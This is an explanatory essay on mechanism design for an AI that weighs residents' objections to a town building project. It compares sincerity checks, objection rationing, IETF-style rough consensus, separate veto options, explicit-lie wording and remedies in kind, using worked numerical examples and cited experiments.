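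With two people, the best preset weight ω for a bare objection solves

E[*h*] = E[max(ω, *h* − *c*)],

where *h* is the harm to someone who opposes the plan and E means the average. If *h* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12, ω is 0 when checks are free, because anyone with a real harm can prove it. It is about 4.9 when a check costs 2. Once a check costs 6 or more, every objection counts as the average harm of 6, and nobody gains by giving details. Larger groups have no such simple formula.

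The AI never has to decide whether a resident believed her claim. If she honestly overestimated the harm, she loses a decision she would also have lost had she known the truth. But the rule also removes each resident's veto, so the person whose harm is 9 has to live with the plan without compensation.

An AI that pays buyouts could keep the veto and add the checks. Each payment would then depend on the resident's own claim, so the AI would have to check every claim it pays. If a reliable check cost 2 per resident, none of the town's 20 feigners would gain by objecting. The AI would spend 110 on the 5 harmed residents, including the checks, and have 340 left. However, like Erlanson and Kleiner's rule, this would require the AI to commit to paying for checks even though it expects them to confirm every claim.

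Liars can also protect each other. In another of their examples, here with the two sides swapped, checks are free and a vote with no stated harm or benefit counts as 1. One person would gain 5 from a plan and two would lose 2 each, so it should go ahead. If one of the two claims a harm of 6, his claim is decisive, so the AI checks it and catches him. If both claim 6, the plan stops, and it would still stop if only one of them had made the claim. Neither claim is therefore decisive, and the AI checks nobody.

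All of this requires a measurable harm. Erlanson and Kleiner also consider a check that exposes a lie only with probability *p* and otherwise seems to confirm it. A person with a strong claim can then have at most 1/(1 − *p*) times the chance of getting her way that someone who merely objects has, or else everyone would make strong claims. She can be at most twice as likely to succeed if *p* is 0.5, and only about 5% more likely if *p* is 0.05. The AI must also check some claims that aren't decisive, because otherwise a liar would lose nothing when the check worked and might win when it failed.

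A noise meter might make *p* high, but *p* is close to zero for objections based on distress or principle, so the AI has to give all those objections about the same weight.

### Rationing strong objections

When people have to choose which objections to press, their choices can reveal how strongly they feel, even if nobody can check. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) considers a group that faces many similar decisions. Each person must report strong and weak feelings in the proportions in which they would normally occur. For example, if people typically feel strongly about a quarter of decisions, each person can claim to feel strongly about only a quarter of them.

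Suppose four projects would affect a resident. One would cost her 8 and the others 2 each. A strong objection stops a project 90% of the time and a mild one 30% of the time. If she could object strongly to all four, she would. If she has only one strong objection, using it on the worst project saves her an average of

0.9 × 8 + 0.3 × (2 + 2 + 2) = 9,

while using it on one of the others saves her 5.4. She therefore has a reason to be honest about which project is worst, provided she expects a strong objection to work equally well on each.

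Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that as the number of decisions grows, the group can get arbitrarily close to the results it would achieve if everyone were honest, without paying anyone. The share of decisions on which people have to misreport shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of decisions, so halving that share takes four times as many decisions. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, loosened a bound in the 2007 paper's definition of near-truthfulness, but the main result still holds.

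Some misreporting remains because a resident who feels strongly about none of the four projects must still say she feels strongly about one. The AI could avoid this by asking which project matters most to her, which she can answer truthfully.

Rationing works less well when objections earn cash. A buyout of 20 is worth the same to a feigner on every project, so she has no reason to save her objection for one that matters. But she can use it only once. If each resident had one paid objection for every ten projects, the town's 20 feigners would average 2 feigned objections per project instead of 20. If 5 different residents were harmed each time, buyouts would average 140 per project and leave 310.

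The same limit would be very unfair to someone the projects often harm. A resident who lives beside the builders' yard might suffer a harm of 20 from each of the ten projects. She would receive 20 and bear the other 180, while a neighbour with no grievance would also receive 20.

Jackson and Sonnenschein noticed a similar problem in a bargaining example. A seller has 500 items to sell and, by chance, values all of them highly. The rule makes her report low values for many of them, so she loses by taking part. They solve this by letting anyone withdraw from the whole set of decisions after seeing the results, in which case everything stays as it was. Little is lost if values are independent, because such bad luck is then extremely rare.

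In the town, a resident who lives beside the yard this year will probably still live there next year, so her harms aren't independent. If she withdrew, she would block all ten projects. The proof also fails in some settings if people can withdraw from single decisions, as a unanimity rule allows. Rationing is therefore more a substitute for the universal veto than a way to protect it from abuse.

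The AI could give people near the yard a larger allowance, but it would have to know how often projects really harm them. In *Quota Mechanisms*, Ball and Kattwinkel (2023) calculated how much worse quotas over a limited number of decisions perform when the designer misjudges how common each kind of preference is. In a related model, from *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026), the decision maker knows even less. If they don't know how the circumstances of different decisions are related, they gain nothing by linking the decisions.

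Neighbours might also coordinate their strong objections. For groups of three or more, Jackson and Sonnenschein's rule replaces reports with random ones if the reports match each other more than chance would allow. This could penalise honest residents, because people on the same street hear the same noise and would object to the same projects.

### Judging the reason instead of the speaker

Another approach is to judge objections by the problems they identify, not by how many people raise them. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, tries to do this. Its working groups have no fixed membership and aren't supposed to vote. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains that they look for "rough consensus" instead. The chair asks objectors what is wrong with a proposal, and the group must either fix the problem or give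 a good reason for accepting it. The chair can then go ahead even if an objector still disagrees.

In one of Resnick's examples, 100 people support a protocol, but a few point out that it will congest the network. If nobody answers them, there is no consensus. In another, a group considers a member's algorithm and decides to keep the established one. He recruits 100 people, mostly from his own company, to write in support. The chair asks each of them for new information and gets no reply, so she can go ahead without knowing whether they meant what they wrote.

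In the town, 25 objections might raise only three problems, and 20 copies of a complaint about night noise would need only one answer. It also wouldn't matter who raised a problem. Even an invented story about contaminated soil would count if a survey then found contamination. Resnick holds that a group must address a serious problem even if the person who raised it has disappeared. A rule like this could protect residents who stay silent, as long as somebody else mentions what will harm them.

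Resnick also rejects agreements in which objectors give up or trade their objections for favours, because the technical problem remains. Buyouts can have the same flaw, since an AI that pays a resident to withdraw a warning about unsafe foundations doesn't fix the foundations.

The recruits in Resnick's example gave themselves away because they had nothing to add. With a chatbot, each could now send a different technical argument, and the chair would have to read them all. A campaign could delay a project this way even if every argument was bad.

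Judging an objection by its reasons also brings back discretion. Resnick writes that finding rough consensus "relies heavily on the good judgement" of whoever does it. The chair must decide whether the group has really considered a problem and whether the objection is more than a matter of taste. Resnick calls overruling a hundred objectors probably the hardest decision a chair can face. He also admits that many IETF practices don't follow these principles, so his account is better evidence of what the rule is meant to do than of how well it works.

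Residents can't test how much an ugly building matters the way engineers can test whether a protocol congests a network, so an AI could dismiss many sincere objections as matters of taste.

Holacracy, a system for running organisations without conventional managers, gives the person running a meeting, called the facilitator, less discretion. Under its constitution, a proposal passes unless someone raises a valid objection. Broadly, the objector must argue that the proposal would do harm, that the harm would be new, that it would affect one of her own roles, and, if the harm is only a prediction, that waiting to see what happens would be unsafe. In version 4.1 of the constitution, the facilitator can judge whether she has given a reasoned argument on each point, but not whether the argument is correct.

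This makes it harder for a facilitator to dismiss an objection he dislikes, but easier for a fluent objector to get a false one accepted. An AI that judged whether arguments were correct would stop more false objections, but it would have more chances to make mistakes. Its mistakes would also affect more people at once. If it wrongly decided that night noise was harmless, it would wrongly reject every resident kept awake by the noise, while a sincerity check might wrongly reject only one of them. Still, people can contest a public finding about noise with measurements, which is easier than proving that they are honest.

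### Letting people disagree without using a veto

Some people block a plan only because they have no milder way to express doubt. *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) compared unanimity with a rule that lets people vote yes, vote no or veto. Under that rule, a proposal passes if a majority votes yes and nobody vetoes it.

They ran the experiment with 864 participants in groups of nine. A computer secretly chose a red or a blue jar and privately showed each participant one ball from it. The group then voted on which jar it was, and everyone earned more if the group was right. Red was the status quo, so choosing blue was like approving a plan. In the first version, 70% of the balls in each jar matched its colour. In the second, a red ball was almost conclusive evidence of a red jar. The table shows how often groups chose the wrong jar in the second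 half of the experiment.

| Rule | Both colours equally informative | Red ball almost conclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 12.3% | 29.3% |
| Unanimity | 38.3% | 10.0% |
| Majority with a veto | 12.7% | 13.3% |
| Majority with a veto, relabelled | 36.3% | 15.7% |

Unanimity did badly in the first version because honest doubts were common even when the plan was good. When the jar was blue, the chance that all nine participants saw a blue ball was only about 4%, so if everyone with a red ball had blocked blue, the group would nearly always have rejected it. Many participants with red balls voted for blue to compensate, but not enough of them did. A separate veto let them report a red ball without deciding the result alone. In the second version, the difference between unanimity and majority with a veto was small enough to be due to chance.

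The last row shows the effect of changing only the labels. A no vote became "abstain" and the veto became "red". In the first version, participants who saw a red ball then used the veto 27.6% of the time, up from 2.3%. An AI that gave residents a single button marked "object" might likewise receive vetoes from people who only wanted to mention the dust. It could instead offer separate buttons for concerns and refusals.

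A separate veto wouldn't discourage feigned objections. All the participants in the experiment wanted the same result, so none had a reason to feign an objection. *Get Rid of Unanimity* (Bouton and colleagues, 2014), which sets out the theory behind the experiment, also considers people who oppose the proposal for private reasons, and these people always use the veto. The town's 20 feigners would do the same if they could get a buyout only by vetoing. The rule would help the AI mainly by letting sincere people express weak doubts without stopping the project.

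### Making a false claim a plain lie

Many people dislike lying, and the wording of a form can make it harder for them to ignore that they are lying. Brown, Park and Velez (2026) tested this with 159 participants in *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms*. In each round, two participants played workers, each privately assigned to be a beginner or an expert, and a third played their employer. The employer earned more when the workers reported their types truthfully. Two beginners earned more if both claimed to be experts than if both told the truth.

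Some workers reported by typing a neutral label such as "Option B". Others had to type a full statement such as "I am an expert". The payoffs were the same, but beginners posed as experts about 80% of the time with neutral labels and only 35% of the time when they had to state the lie. When workers could also decline to answer, beginners in the full-statement version posed as experts about 40% of the time.

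In the version without the option to decline, 4 of 24 workers claimed to be experts in all ten paid rounds despite the explicit wording, compared with 16 of 24 who chose the equivalent option under neutral labels.

The town's AI could ask each objector to write, in her own words, what harm she expects and how bad she thinks it will be. If this reduced feigning in the same proportion, the 20 feigned objections would fall to about 9. Buyouts would cost roughly 275, leaving 175, and the AI wouldn't have to disbelieve any harmed resident. But the form should ask what the objector expects, not what she is certain will happen, or it could deter honest people who are unsure.

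The effect would probably be smaller in the town. In the experiment, a beginner's lie in any round raised his partner's earnings, not his own, and he gained only if his partner lied too. A resident who feigns an objection receives the 20 herself. Some of the 20 feigners may also be people who would lie even if they had to state the lie outright. If an assistant writes the statement, the resident may never have to admit to herself that she is lying.

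### Remedies that only a harmed person wants

Cash attracts people without a grievance because it is useful to everyone. A remedy in kind, such as a repair, may be worth much less to them. Suppose the AI offers soundproof windows that cost it 20. They are worth 20 to a resident whom the noise would keep awake, but only 3 to someone it wouldn't affect. If inventing a story takes effort equivalent to 12, an unaffected resident has no reason to object. Even if a chatbot reduces that effort to 3, she only breaks even. The AI spends 100 on the 5 harmed residents and keeps 350, as it would if nobody lied.

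This works only if the two groups value the remedy very differently. If the windows also kept the house warm, they might be worth 10 to anyone, and a resident who could invent a story for 3 would gain 7 by lying. A portable remedy would be worse because she could sell it. Harmed people may also lose out. A harmed resident who would rather move her bedroom might value the windows at only 12 and prefer the cash.

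Changing the project can remove a second person's reason to object. Suppose quieter machinery costs 90 and prevents all the harm. The AI orders it after one true complaint about noise, and another 20 false ones would not change the decision. The project has 360 left, and no resident receives a payment. A rival builder might still complain to raise the project's costs, but the AI can measure the noise before spending the money. These figures are invented. In a real town, whether repairs would work better than cash payments depends on what the repairs cost and how much unaffected people want them.

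Under a unanimity rule, a holdout could refuse the repair and demand money. To prevent this, the AI must be able to decide that a repair has met her objection even if she disagrees. If she objects to noise, the AI could promise in advance to keep the noise level at her window below a stated limit and let an independent inspector measure it.

Some objections can't be resolved by improving the design. If a resident believes it is wrong to build on an old burial ground, better windows won't address her objection, and offering her cash would attract claims from people who don't share her belief. The AI could move the building or abandon it. Neither would benefit someone who feigned the objection for money, but both might suit a neighbour who feigned it to keep his view.
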